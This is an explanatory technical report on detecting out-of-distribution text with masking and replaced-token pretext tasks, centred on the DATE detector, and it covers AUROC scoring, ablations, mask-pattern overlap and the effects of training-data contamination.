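# Detecting out-of-distribution text with masking and word-replacement tasks: how the scores work and where they fail

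## Familiar text, novel text and how a detector is graded

Out-of-distribution detection for text means finding incoming texts that differ in kind from those a model learned from. For example, a detector trained only on sports news should give a report on a court ruling a higher score than it gives match reports and transfer news, even without examples of court reports or a list of subjects to look out for. An editor or another program can then use the score to set the report aside. Manolache, Brad and Burceanu (2021) describe a very similar case in *DATE*. Their detector, also called DATE, learns by inspecting text with some of its words swapped, and the version trained only on sports news flagged an item about a bankruptcy judge and a pay cut for unionised airline workers.

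A distribution here is a source that produces some texts often, some rarely and some almost never. Familiar text comes from the distribution that supplied the training texts, and novel text comes from any other. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies more formally as all items x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of x under the familiar distribution and τ is a low cut-off.

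These two definitions can classify the same text differently. A tribunal's decision on a cyclist's doping appeal is genuine but rare sports news, so it is familiar by origin but may fall below the probability cut-off. In Ruff and colleagues' example, a dog among cats is an anomaly, while a rare breed of cat is an outlier. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. It still matters to whoever runs the detector, because flagging the doping appeal is a false alarm and flagging the court ruling is a correct detection, yet both may get the same score.

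Research on this problem goes by two main names, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by how they treat the familiar data. Anomaly detection treats it as a single group, while out-of-distribution detection usually starts from a classifier with several classes, which must still sort familiar inputs correctly while rejecting the rest. The sports-only detector is therefore an example of anomaly detection, and a program that sorts news into sports, business or science and rejects anything else is an example of out-of-distribution detection.

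Actual usage is looser. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that researchers use the names interchangeably. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, a review of work on natural language processing, include a group of methods that use neither novel examples nor class labels, which is effectively anomaly detection. *AP-OOD* (2026) calls a cooking recipe "out-of-distribution" when it is given to a model that summarises news, a task with no classes.

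### Tokens, masks and pretext tasks

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a widely used model from Google, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A word outside the vocabulary becomes several tokens. In DATE's examples, "jailing" appears as "jail" and "##ing", where the hash signs mark a fragment that continues the word before it.

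To mask a token is to replace it with a reserved symbol, usually written [MASK]. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) masked 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random and trained the model to restore them from the words on both sides. In "the striker missed the [MASK] in the last minute", the missing word could be "penalty" or "chance" but is unlikely to be "verdict". The model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the lower the probability it gives the true word, the larger its error. Teachers and psychologists call this exercise a cloze test, which Devlin and colleagues cite as their inspiration.

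Restoring hidden words is a pretext task, meaning a task whose answers come from the text itself. Because the hidden words are already known, millions of exercises can be made without human labelling. The task is called a pretext because its purpose is to make the model learn what it needs to know about the text to restore the words, and nobody needs the words themselves.

Detectors have a further reason to use such a task. An ordinary classifier trained only on sports news would see the same label on every text, so it could answer "sports" to any input, make no mistakes in training and be useless afterwards. Salehi and colleagues describe this trivial solution as the central difficulty of learning from one class. They also describe a way around it from image research, which is to transform each input in one of several known ways and train the model to identify the transformation. A model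 can fail at this task, as it can at restoring a hidden word, and the detector can measure its failures on a new text.

The detector then relies on the model learning the characteristics of familiar text and not those of anomalies. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), who use the training error directly as an anomaly score in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, expect this of a model tuned on familiar text. But nothing in the training prevents the model from learning characteristics that anomalies share. Court reports and match reports, for example, have the same grammar and most of the same common words, so a model that has become good at restoring "on Tuesday" in one will restore it in the other. Comparable expectations have failed elsewhere. Salehi and colleagues, whose survey deals mostly with images, report that models which generate data piece by piece sometimes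 assign higher likelihood to abnormal inputs than to normal ones.

### Training on one class, testing on the rest

The sports detector works in the one-class setting, which means it trains only on familiar text, with no class labels and no examples of novel text. All the familiar text counts as one class, even if it covers sports as varied as football, tennis and sailing.

Few datasets are made for testing such detectors, so researchers adapt ones made for classifiers. In DATE, Manolache and colleagues apply the common method to AG News, a set of news items in four topics (business, science and technology, sports, world) with 30,000 training items and 1,900 held-out items per topic. They train on one topic, treating it as familiar and the other three as novel, and repeat this for each topic. They use the topic labels to build the test and score the answers.

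With sports as the familiar topic, the held-out set has 1,900 familiar and 5,700 novel texts, so three quarters of the test is novel. Few real streams of text contain such a high proportion of novel text. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) instead makes a single topic novel ("World" in AG News), treats the others as familiar, and removes novel texts until they make up less than 10% of the total. Mai and colleagues run both designs, once with a single label as familiar and once with all labels but one. In the second design, the detector must learn a much broader range of familiar text, so a result from one design is poor evidence about the other.

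Even within one test design, scores depend a good deal on which class is treated as familiar. DATE groups 20 Newsgroups, an older collection of forum posts, into six broad subjects. The same method with the same settings scores 92.1 out of 100 when computing is familiar and 69.7 when science is, while guessing scores 50. An average over the subjects doesn't show this difference. The labels are also only a rough measure of novelty. An article on a football club's debts may be labelled "business", and the test then counts it as novel to a sports detector, although many sports pages would publish it.

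"Semi-supervised" means different things in different papers, which matters when comparing their results. In DATE, Manolache and colleagues use it for training on clean familiar text, and "unsupervised" for training on familiar text with some novel texts mixed in. The share of unlabelled novel texts in the training data is the contamination, so 500 court reports in a supposed sports archive of 10,000 items make 5%. Ruff and colleagues call DATE's use of "semi-supervised" "confusing terminology" and keep the word for training sets in which some items, often including known anomalies, carry labels. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), a large comparison of text detectors, likewise reserves it for methods that learn from a few labelled anomalies. A "semi-supervised" figure in DATE therefore comes from a detector trained without novel examples, while the same label elsewhere can mean that the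 detector had several.

The clean setting is also somewhat idealised. Ruff and colleagues think that few training sets in practice can confidently be called entirely normal, and *TAD-Bench* (2025) drops this assumption by training on all available data, about 3% of which is anomalous.

### What has changed, and by how much

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which vary with the label a task assigns to the text, and background features, which do not depend on the label. A text can be novel through a change in either. A semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which it has no category for. A background shift is a change in the background features. For example, film reviews and book reviews use much the same words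 of praise, such as "best" and "beautifully", but book reviews use "book" in place of "movie".

So the same change can be semantic for one task and background for another. A move from film reviews to book reviews is background if the task is to judge whether the reviewer was pleased, but semantic if the task is to sort reviews by product. A one-class detector has no labels, and its training data don't determine which changes matter to its owner. The owner of the sports detector has to decide whether it should flag a fan's rant about last night's match, which has the right subject but the wrong style.

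There is a case for accepting unfamiliar text that a classifier can still label correctly. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. It was 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% accurate on film reviews. A detector based on how well a language model predicts each text still separated the two collections almost perfectly. Using that detector to screen inputs would have rejected thousands of texts that the classifier handled well. Yang and colleagues note that most research therefore aims to detect semantic shift. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system may be right to reject anything that differs from its training data in any way.

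Tests also differ in how far the novel text is from the familiar text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) takes far novelty from a different dataset, such as film-review sentences when the familiar text is newsgroup posts. It takes near novelty from the same domain but with different labels. For example, half the types of request that bank customers make are familiar and the other half are novel. The court ruling is near novelty for the sports detector if it comes from the same news agency as the sports stories, with the same house style and way of opening a story. The usual AG News test is also a near test by that standard.

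Near novelty is generally harder to detect than far novelty. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text and used its confidence to spot words from other sources. The method scored 80 on words from tweets but only 61 on words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose; guessing would score 50. Tests of far novelty make a detector look better than it is. Arora and colleagues doubt that the most extreme of these tests, which use inputs meant for an entirely different task, resemble common use, because people mostly know what a system is for.

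### AUROC

AUROC, the scale used here, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel texts caught against the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged, at every possible alarm threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

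We can work it out by hand for a few texts. For example, three sports reports might have anomaly scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three court reports might have scores of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. We compare each court report with each sports report, counting a win when the court report scores higher and half a win for a tie.

| | Sports 0.10 | Sports 0.20 | Sports 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 0.30 | win | win | loss |
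| Court 0.60 | win | win | win |
| Court 0.80 | win | win | win |

Eight of the nine comparisons are wins, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 88.9%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all six or raising the top score from 0.80 to 80 would not change it.

Suppose a second detector gives the sports reports scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 and the court reports 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. The court reports at 0.20 and 0.40 score lower than every sports report, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than two of the three. The court report therefore has the higher score in two of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 22.2%. This is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the detector tends to rank court reports as more typical of sports news than sports reports themselves. The scores still carry information, since reversing their sign raises the AUROC to 7/9, or 77.8%. But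 knowing that the sign needs reversing requires labelled novel texts, which the one-class setting rules out, and a reversal that helps with court reports may lower the AUROC on recipes.

Reversed rankings occur with real data. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on RTE, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and treated low confidence as the sign of novelty. When the novel pairs came from SNLI, a dataset for much the same task, the AUROC was 45.1%. The classifier was also more accurate on the SNLI pairs than on the RTE pairs, 82.0% against 75.1%, so its confidence on SNLI was justified, even though it was a poor indicator of which dataset a pair came from.

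With sports as the familiar topic, DATE's AUROC is 95.9%. This means that when a random sports text is paired with a random text from another topic, DATE scores the second as more novel about 96% of the time. AUROC does not determine the threshold for flagging a text. Unlike AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, it also does not depend on how common novel texts are. If they made up 3% of the test set instead of three quarters, the AUROC would still be 95.9%, apart from sampling error, but a far larger share of the flagged texts would be false alarms.

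## Choosing how to corrupt the text and what the model must predict

The sports detector needs a pretext task that it will do well on sports news and badly on other texts. The idea behind DATE's task comes from image research. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, took images of a single class, such as dogs, and made 72 versions of each by combining an optional mirror flip, nine shifts (up, down, sideways, diagonally or not at all) and four rotations. They trained a network to predict which of the 72 combinations had been applied from the altered image alone. To score a new image, they put it through all 72 combinations and measured how closely the network's predictions resembled its predictions for dogs.

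A network that tells an upright dog from a dog turned on its side has to learn where heads and legs usually go, which helps little with a picture of a lorry. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method's AUROC averaged 86.0 over the ten choices of familiar class, compared with 64.8 for the best of six alternatives. It did much worse on some very varied classes, scoring only 58.0 when the familiar class, from another collection, was invertebrates other than insects.

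Three experiments with handwritten digits show how much the choice of transformation matters. Golan and El-Yaniv first made 8 the familiar digit and 3 the novel one, with a mirror flip as the only transformation, and got an AUROC of 64.6. An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the network could hardly learn to tell the two versions apart. When they swapped the digits, the AUROC rose to 95.7, because a mirrored 3 is easy to recognise. When they kept 8 as the familiar digit but shifted it by seven pixels instead of flipping it, the AUROC was 91.9.

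The network must be able to identify which transformation was applied to familiar images. It also helps if the network can't do this for novel images, and if the altered image keeps most of the original's content. Golan and El-Yaniv tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve, but dropped all three when the scores fell. They suspect that such changes remove features the network needs.

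Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *E3Outlier* (2022) extends a method they first presented in 2019. The method applies the same idea to image collections that already contain some outliers. Its alterations include cutting an image into patches and rearranging them. The 2019 version used 111 alterations, according to Manolache's thesis *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024), which covers both this method and DATE.

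A reviewer of the 2019 paper pointed out a possible shortcut (NeurIPS, 2019). Shifting an image one step to the left leaves an empty column on the right. If the program fills that column with zeros, the network can detect the shift from the blank strip, whether the image shows a dog or a lorry, without learning anything about dogs. Another reviewer noted that the alterations were specific to images but thought the idea could inspire methods for text.

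### What text offers in place of a rotation

Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating an image. Reversing the word order of a match report is easy to detect, but "minute last the in" looks just as wrong in a court report, so the model would do equally well on both. Detecting that the first ten words were dropped would be too hard even in a match report, because what remains is often ordinary text.

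Replacing individual words can avoid both problems. In "the striker missed the verdict in the last minute", a model trained on sports news can easily detect that "verdict" is out of place, but it has much less basis for judging which words belong in a court ruling. Replacing words also leaves most of the text unchanged. The three tasks in this report all hide or replace words, but they differ in what the model must predict.

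In masked-token prediction, the model must predict the hidden word itself, but several words may fit equally well. If the hidden word was "penalty" and the model divides its probability between "penalty" and "chance", it incurs a loss even though the sentence is familiar. The model also gets feedback only on the hidden tokens, which are 15% of the text in BERT's case, and it trains on text with mask symbols, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

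Replaced-token detection is an easier task than predicting masked words, and it covers more of the words in the text. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that DATE builds on. A small network, the generator, fills each gap with a word to which it gives a high probability. A larger network, the discriminator, then classifies every token as original or replaced. If the generator happens to restore the hidden word, the correct label is "original".

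Clark and colleagues designed this to train general language models faster, and they tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. ELECTRA scored 85.0, and a BERT model of the same size scored 82.2. When they trained the discriminator only on the 15% of tokens that had been masked, its score fell to 82.4, so most of the gain came from learning on every token. These results are good evidence about how efficiently a model learns from text, but GLUE doesn't measure whether the model can tell sports news from court reports.

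Their paper also contains a formula that bears more directly on anomaly detection. For a given position in a text, let p be the probability of a word there in the training distribution, g the probability that the generator would put it there, and a the number of unmasked tokens for each masked one. A perfect discriminator would then give the word this probability of being original:

D = p(a + g) / (ap + g)

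Suppose the program masks half of the tokens, so that a = 1, and fills the gaps with words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000, so that g = 1/30,000. If "penalty" has a probability of 0.2 in our sentence about the striker, D is 0.9999. If "verdict" has a probability of one in a million, D is 0.03. With random replacements, D depends on the word only through p, and rises with p. The discriminator therefore learns much the same thing as a model trained on masked-token prediction, which is how well each word fits its place in familiar text, but without having to predict which of 30,000 words belongs there.

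The results would be very different if the generator had learned the familiar text perfectly. Then g = p, and with half the tokens masked the formula simplifies to (1 + p)/2. "Penalty" now gets 0.60 and "verdict" 0.50. The generator would almost never produce "verdict", so the discriminator would not classify it as a likely replacement. The formula describes an ideal discriminator that sees the rest of the text intact, which no real one does when half the words are wrong. Still, it suggests that the plausible replacements that help ELECTRA learn language could make a detector worse.

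### How DATE trains

DATE combines replaced-token detection with a third task, mask-pattern classification, in which the model makes one prediction for the whole text. Manolache and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the headline "bank hikes prices before election".

1. Before training starts, the program draws K mask patterns at random, all with the same number of masked positions, and keeps them for good. One pattern for a five-word text could be [0, 0, 1, 0, 1], where 1 means "mask this position".
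2. For each training text, the program picks one of the K patterns. This one hides "prices" and "election".
3. The generator fills the gaps, which might give "bank hikes fees before referendum".
4. The discriminator judges each word. The correct answers are original, original, replaced, original, replaced.
5. The discriminator also names the pattern, choosing among all K. It does this with a second set of output layers, which read a single vector for the whole text.

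DATE's fixed list of patterns makes its task resemble the one with 72 image transformations. ELECTRA has no such list because it draws new positions for every text.

In the fourth step, the discriminator classifies each word separately, so its answers may form a pattern that isn't in the list. Manolache's thesis gives the example of "the cat is purring" with two patterns in the list, one that masks the second and fourth words and one that masks the first and fourth. The discriminator could label all four words as replaced, which matches neither pattern. The fifth step requires it to pick a pattern from the list, which forces it to assess the words together.

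It is unclear how much this adds. With 50 patterns that each cover half the text, a correct judgement about one position rules out about half the list, and eight such judgements usually leave a single candidate. The fifth step should therefore be fairly easy for a discriminator that is good at the fourth. Clark and colleagues had also tried adding a task about the whole text to ELECTRA. They left 20% of the input sentences intact and trained the model to predict whether the input had been corrupted at all. To their surprise, this slightly lowered the scores on later tasks. However, their task was cruder than DATE's, and they weren't trying to detect anomalies.

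Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 100 × L(pattern) + 50 × L(tokens) + L(generator)

The pattern loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the discriminator gives the correct pattern. The token loss sums the same quantity for the correct answer at every token, and the generator loss sums it for the hidden words the generator should have restored. The weight of 50 comes from ELECTRA, where Clark and colleagues picked it from five values between 1 and 100. They note that a choice between two answers typically produces a much lower loss than a choice among 30,000. If the replacements are random words, the generator has nothing to learn, so its loss is left out.

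The balance between the other two depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over tokens. Early in training, when the discriminator still gives every option equal probability, each token contributes a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the pattern contributes ln 50, or 3.91. The published formula sums over tokens, so for a text of 26 tokens, the weighted loss is about 900 from the tokens and 390 from the pattern. If a program averaged instead, the tokens would contribute only 35, and the pattern task would dominate the start of training. Anyone rebuilding DATE from the paper should check which method the program uses before copying the weights.

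The discriminator is small. It has four Transformer layers (the standard building block of BERT and its successors) with vectors of 256 numbers, whereas ELECTRA's smallest model has twelve layers of the same width. DATE starts from random weights and trains on familiar text only, for about 5,000 updates on average. The settings are the same for every familiar class within a dataset:

| | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
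|---|---|---|
| Longest text, in tokens | 128 | 498 |
| Mask patterns | 50 | 25 |
| Share of tokens masked | 50% | 25% |

Manolache and colleagues also strip the 20 Newsgroups posts of punctuation, numbers, very common words and short words before training. Their printed examples from AG News lack such words too, and one begins "dolphins steelers play sunday night". The discriminator therefore receives mostly content words and very little grammar, which removes much of what match reports and court reports have in common. A detector for ordinary prose might behave differently from one tested on texts prepared this way.

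### The results, and which parts of the design matter

DATE's AUROC averages 83.2 over the six subjects of 20 Newsgroups and 90.0 over the four topics of AG News. The paper compares it with three earlier methods that start from pretrained word vectors. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around the familiar texts, CVDD measures how far a text lies from a few learned themes, and the isolation forest counts the random splits needed to separate a text from the rest.

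| Average AUROC | 20 Newsgroups | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| DATE | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| One-class SVM | 71.6 | 84.0 |
| CVDD | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| Isolation forest | 63.7 | 78.6 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13.5 and 6.9 points over CVDD. The one-class SVM did better than CVDD on both datasets, so DATE's lead over it is smaller, at nearly 12 points and 6 points. The thesis adds mSVDD, a newer relative of the one-class SVM, which averages 78.1 on 20 Newsgroups and cuts DATE's lead there to about 5 points. DATE still comes first in all ten classes. The comparison favours the rivals in one respect, because Manolache and colleagues chose each rival's best configuration separately for each class but kept DATE's settings fixed.

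An ablation on AG News tested which parts of the design matter by changing one at a time. The full system uses both tasks, random replacement words, 50 patterns and a mask rate of 50%.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.0 |
| Token judgements only | 89.4 |
| Pattern classification only | 85.9 |
| Small learned generator | 89.3 |
| Larger learned generator | 89.8 |
| 5 patterns | 87.5 |
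| 10 patterns | 89.2 |
| 25 patterns | 89.8 |
| 100 patterns | 89.8 |
| 15% masked | 89.5 |
| 25% masked | 89.5 |
| ELECTRA adapted for anomaly detection | 84.6 |

Mask-pattern classification is the paper's main novelty, and adding it to token judgements raises the AUROC from 89.4 to 90.0. The result for pattern classification alone is harder to interpret. DATE computes its anomaly score from the token judgements, but a discriminator trained only to classify patterns has not learned to make them, so that version must have used a different score.

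The larger gap is between token judgements in DATE, which score 89.4, and the adapted ELECTRA, which scores 84.6. Both judge tokens and use random replacements, but ELECTRA masks 15% of the tokens and draws a new mask for every text, while DATE masks 50% and reuses 50 patterns. The 4.8-point gap therefore mixes the effects of two changes. In the full system, reducing the mask rate to 15% lowers the score by only half a point, which would mean that most of the gap comes from the fixed patterns. But doubling the number of patterns from 50 to 100 lowers the score by only 0.2 points, and it seems odd that drawing a new mask for every text should lower it so much more.

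The two changes may reinforce each other, or they may matter more when pattern classification is absent. Manolache and colleagues report that training on token judgements alone can be very unstable, with the AUROC peaking early and then dropping steeply, so when they stopped training could also have affected both figures. Two more runs would help a lot, one with token judgements, fixed patterns and 15% masking, and one with new masks for every text at 50%. Without them, the ablation supports using all of DATE's changes together over plain ELECTRA, but it doesn't show that pattern classification is what makes DATE work.

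The published spreads also don't measure chance variation. The paper gives the full system's result as 90.0 ± 4.2, and 4.2 is the standard deviation of the AUROCs for the four topics (90.0, 84.0, 95.9 and 90.1). It therefore measures how much the topics differ in difficulty, not how much the result would change if the same training ran again with different random numbers. Golan and El-Yaniv, by contrast, trained their image detector five times for each class, and the standard error of its mean AUROC was half a point or less for every class of CIFAR-10. Without similar repeats for DATE, the difference of 0.2 points between 50 and 100 patterns means very little, and the 0.6 points for pattern classification could be real or due to chance.

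The same caution applies to the generator. Random words did slightly better than either learned generator and take less compute, so a learned one isn't worth training here. In *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, Manolache suspects that plausible replacements confuse the discriminator because they look too much like familiar text, whereas real anomalies differ from familiar text much more. This explanation fits the formula for D, but it fits the results for the two learned generators less well, because the larger one should produce more plausible words and yet scored higher, 89.8 against 89.3.

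Both were also weak by ELECTRA's standards. Each had a single layer and used vectors of 16 or 64 numbers, compared with the discriminator's 256. Clark and colleagues got their best language models from generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator, and found that stronger generators made the results worse. The DATE experiments didn't include a generator strong enough to compete seriously with the discriminator, so they can't show how a detector would behave with one. Another open choice is which words to mask. DATE picks positions at random, and the thesis proposes masking particular parts of speech as future work.

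### How different the mask patterns are

If two patterns hide nearly the same positions, the discriminator will confuse them, as the image network confused an 8 with its mirror image. Manolache and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely with their settings, and they support the claim with an upper bound on the chance that any two patterns share at least p masked positions:

C(N, 2) × C(S, p) × r², where r = C(S − p, M − p) / C(S, M)

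Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, N is the number of patterns, S is the length of the text and M is the number of masked tokens. The quantity r is the chance that a random pattern covers p particular positions, so r² is the chance that two patterns both cover them. The other two factors count the possible sets of p positions and the possible pairs of patterns.

The paper gives a bound of 0.0005 for 100 patterns, a length of 128 and 12 shared positions. That figure follows if each pattern masks 19 tokens, or 15% of 128. Then r is about 2 × 10⁻¹², there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ sets of 12 positions and 4,950 pairs of patterns, and the bound is 0.00053.

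But the best setting for AG News masks 64 tokens. Two random patterns then share 64 × 64/128 = 32 positions on average, so they almost certainly share at least 12 and overlap heavily by the paper's own measure. The formula gives about 2 × 10¹², which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

It works anyway because overlap is the wrong measure. What lets the discriminator tell two patterns apart is the number of positions that one masks and the other leaves alone. If each masks M positions and they share s, that number is 2(M − s). It grows with the mask rate up to 50%, even though the overlap grows too:

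| Share masked | Masked tokens | Shared by two patterns, on average | Different between them, on average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 3 | 32 | 89.5 |
| 25% | 32 | 8 | 48 | 89.5 |
| 50% | 64 | 32 | 64 | 90.0 |

With 50 patterns at the 50% rate, even the most similar pair will usually differ in more than 40 positions. Manolache and colleagues are therefore right that the patterns are easy to separate, although their bound doesn't show it. The last column suggests that separation wasn't limiting the detector at the lower rates either, since doubling the number of differing positions improved its result by only half a point.

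All of this assumes that the text fills the 128 positions, but many news items are much shorter. As printed in the paper, the item about the bankruptcy judge and the airline workers has 26 tokens, and the preview of the Dolphins and Steelers game has 16. Programs usually fill the remaining positions with a padding symbol, but the paper doesn't explain how the mask patterns apply to it.

If the patterns also cover the padding, and the discriminator processes the altered padding, the task becomes trivial. A model could identify the pattern from the random words in the padding without learning anything about sport, just as it could use a blank column to detect that an image has moved. If the program leaves the padding alone, only the first 16 positions of each pattern affect the football preview. At a mask rate of 50%, two patterns differ in eight of these positions on average. At 15% they differ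 in about four, and about nine of the 1,225 possible pairs would be identical over all 16, so no discriminator could tell them apart. For short texts, it is therefore safer to leave the padding alone and mask about half of the real tokens.

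## Training the model: clean data, a pretrained start and when to stop

Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower its loss on the pretext task. The sports detector depends on the model learning mainly patterns specific to sports texts, such as how a transfer story usually opens, because these won't help it with a court report. But the loss is measured only on sports texts, so two models with the same loss can behave quite differently on court reports.

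Some simple calculus makes the problem clearer. The gradient of a text's loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance η against ḡ, the average gradient of the current batch. For any text x with gradient g(x), in the batch or not, the loss then changes by approximately

ΔL(x) ≈ −η g(x) · ḡ

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the product is positive and the loss on x falls. A batch of match reports can therefore lower the loss on a court report that the model has never processed, for example by teaching the model English grammar. The detector works only if enough of the training teaches things that don't help with court reports, such as the offside rule, and the detector's owner can't directly control how much does.

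Image detectors have failed in this way. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and a detector can use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score. Salehi and colleagues report that autoencoders trained only on normal images can rebuild unseen anomalies with even lower error than normal images, possibly because the autoencoders learn features that both kinds of image share. They also describe Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point. After enough training, the network maps every input there, including anomalies.

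DATE learns to specialise in the familiar topic, at least on AG News. Manolache and colleagues plotted its scores once with sports as the familiar topic and once with world news. The scores of familiar and novel texts overlapped completely at the start of training and were mostly separate by the end.

### When novel texts slip into the training data

There is more theory for contaminated training data, because the novel texts then appear in the loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*, proposed in 2019 that a network trained on an unlabelled mixture reduces its loss on the majority first. They call this inlier priority. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, explain it by splitting the average loss into two parts:

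L = (share of familiar texts) × L(familiar) + (share of novel texts) × L(novel)

With 500 court reports in the sports archive of 10,000 items, training might go like this:

| Stage | Loss on sports | Loss on court reports | Average loss | Part due to court reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 5% |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 21% |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.073 | 34% |

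At the start, cutting the sports loss by 0.10 lowers the average loss by 0.095, while the same cut on court reports lowers it by only 0.005. Sports news can lose this advantage late in training. If some of its words are unpredictable and its loss can't fall much below 0.05, most of the remaining improvement has to come from the court reports. With further training, the model then memorises the court reports, which closes the gap in loss that the detector needs.

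In the 2022 version of their work, Wang and colleagues also derive that the expected squared size of a group's total gradient is roughly proportional to the square of the number of items in the group. With 9,500 sports items and 500 court reports, the squared sizes differ by a factor of 361 and the sizes by about 19. The derivation covers only an untrained network with one hidden layer and random weights.

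The NeurIPS area chair for the 2019 paper objected that it was "seemingly quite obvious" that the gradient grows with the number of samples, and added that autoencoders should show the same effect. A more serious problem is that the derivation doesn't depend on what the items are about, so it applies equally to 500 match reports picked at random from the archive. Their total gradient is also much smaller than that of the other 9,500 items, yet their loss falls just as fast, because what the model learns from the rest applies to them too. Being outnumbered keeps the loss on court reports high only if their gradients also point in a different direction from those of the other items.

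In experiments with images, Wang and colleagues measured how far each batch's update moved the weights in the direction that would reduce a given image's own loss fastest. On average, this distance was similar for familiar and novel images at first, then became larger for familiar ones. *GradStop* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail for a dataset in which 0.96% of the items are anomalies. Throughout training, the average anomaly had a larger gradient than the average normal item. But the normal items' gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, while the anomalies' gradients tended to cancel out.

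The gradients from contamination in a text archive may cancel out less completely. Five hundred court reports from one news agency share a vocabulary and a layout, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. Anomalies that resemble the normal data are a separate problem. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a method based on inlier priority had limited effect on anomalies at the edge of the normal data, whose gradients resemble those of normal items. In the sports archive, a story about a football club's debts would be an anomaly of this kind.

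Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, prove a result about how long the advantage lasts. They study an autoencoder with one hidden layer, in which only the weights before that layer change during training, and they make three main assumptions about the data:

- Normal items lie within a distance ε of one of several cluster centres.
- Anomalies make up no more than a fixed share of each cluster.
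- The anomalies in question are well separated, meaning that each is displaced from its cluster by more than δ + 2ε, where δ is the distance between the two closest centres.

Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, there is a learning rate at which every normal item has a lower error than every well-separated anomaly from training step T₁ to step T₂. The guarantee does not extend past T₂. T₂ comes later if the clusters are tight and similar in size, anomalies are rare, and the starting weights already fit the cluster centres well.

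Kim and Kim then trained autoencoders on 2,000 artificial points around three centres and counted the epochs (passes through the data) for which the AUROC stayed at 90 or above. With 3% anomalies, it stayed there for 391 epochs and peaked at 96.8. With 25%, it stayed there for 94 epochs and peaked at 92.9. Uneven cluster sizes also shortened this period, from 596 epochs to 462 when the largest cluster was 27 times the size of the smallest. If text behaves similarly, a few sailing reports in an archive of mostly football reports could easily be mistaken for contamination.

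This is still very different from DATE's token judgements. The theorem also covers only anomalies in the training set, so it doesn't explain why a model trained on clean sports news should do badly on a court report that arrives after training.

Manolache and colleagues directly tested the effect of contaminated training data on text by adding novel items to DATE's training set for each AG News topic, up to 15% contamination. The average AUROC declined slowly, and at 10% contamination it was still 0.9 points above what they call the state of the art, which was trained on clean data.

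It isn't entirely clear which rival the comparison refers to. The figure caption suggests CVDD, which scored 83.1, and DATE would then have scored about 84.0, level with the one-class SVM. If the rival is the one-class SVM, DATE scored about 84.9. Either way, 10% contamination lowered DATE's score by five or six points from 90.0. The result is respectable against rivals trained on clean data, but the drop is too large to call the performance "extremely robust", as the paper does.

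Mai and colleagues ran a similar test with 5%, 10% and 15% contamination, using three pretext tasks and averaging over several datasets. Their models still outperformed the other methods, including DATE. The most robust used a contrastive task, which trains the model to match two slightly different encodings of the same text among encodings of other texts. Since the contamination in a real archive is usually unknown, it makes sense to inspect the highest-scoring training texts after a first run and remove any that don't belong.

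### Random or pretrained weights

DATE starts from random weights. Manolache and colleagues argue that pretraining would introduce "unwanted prior knowledge about the outliers", so that the model would treat them as normal. This worry is reasonable because BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain plenty about courts, so it can restore many of the hidden words in a court report before any training on the sports archive. But the paper doesn't test the claim, since its ablation never varies the starting weights.

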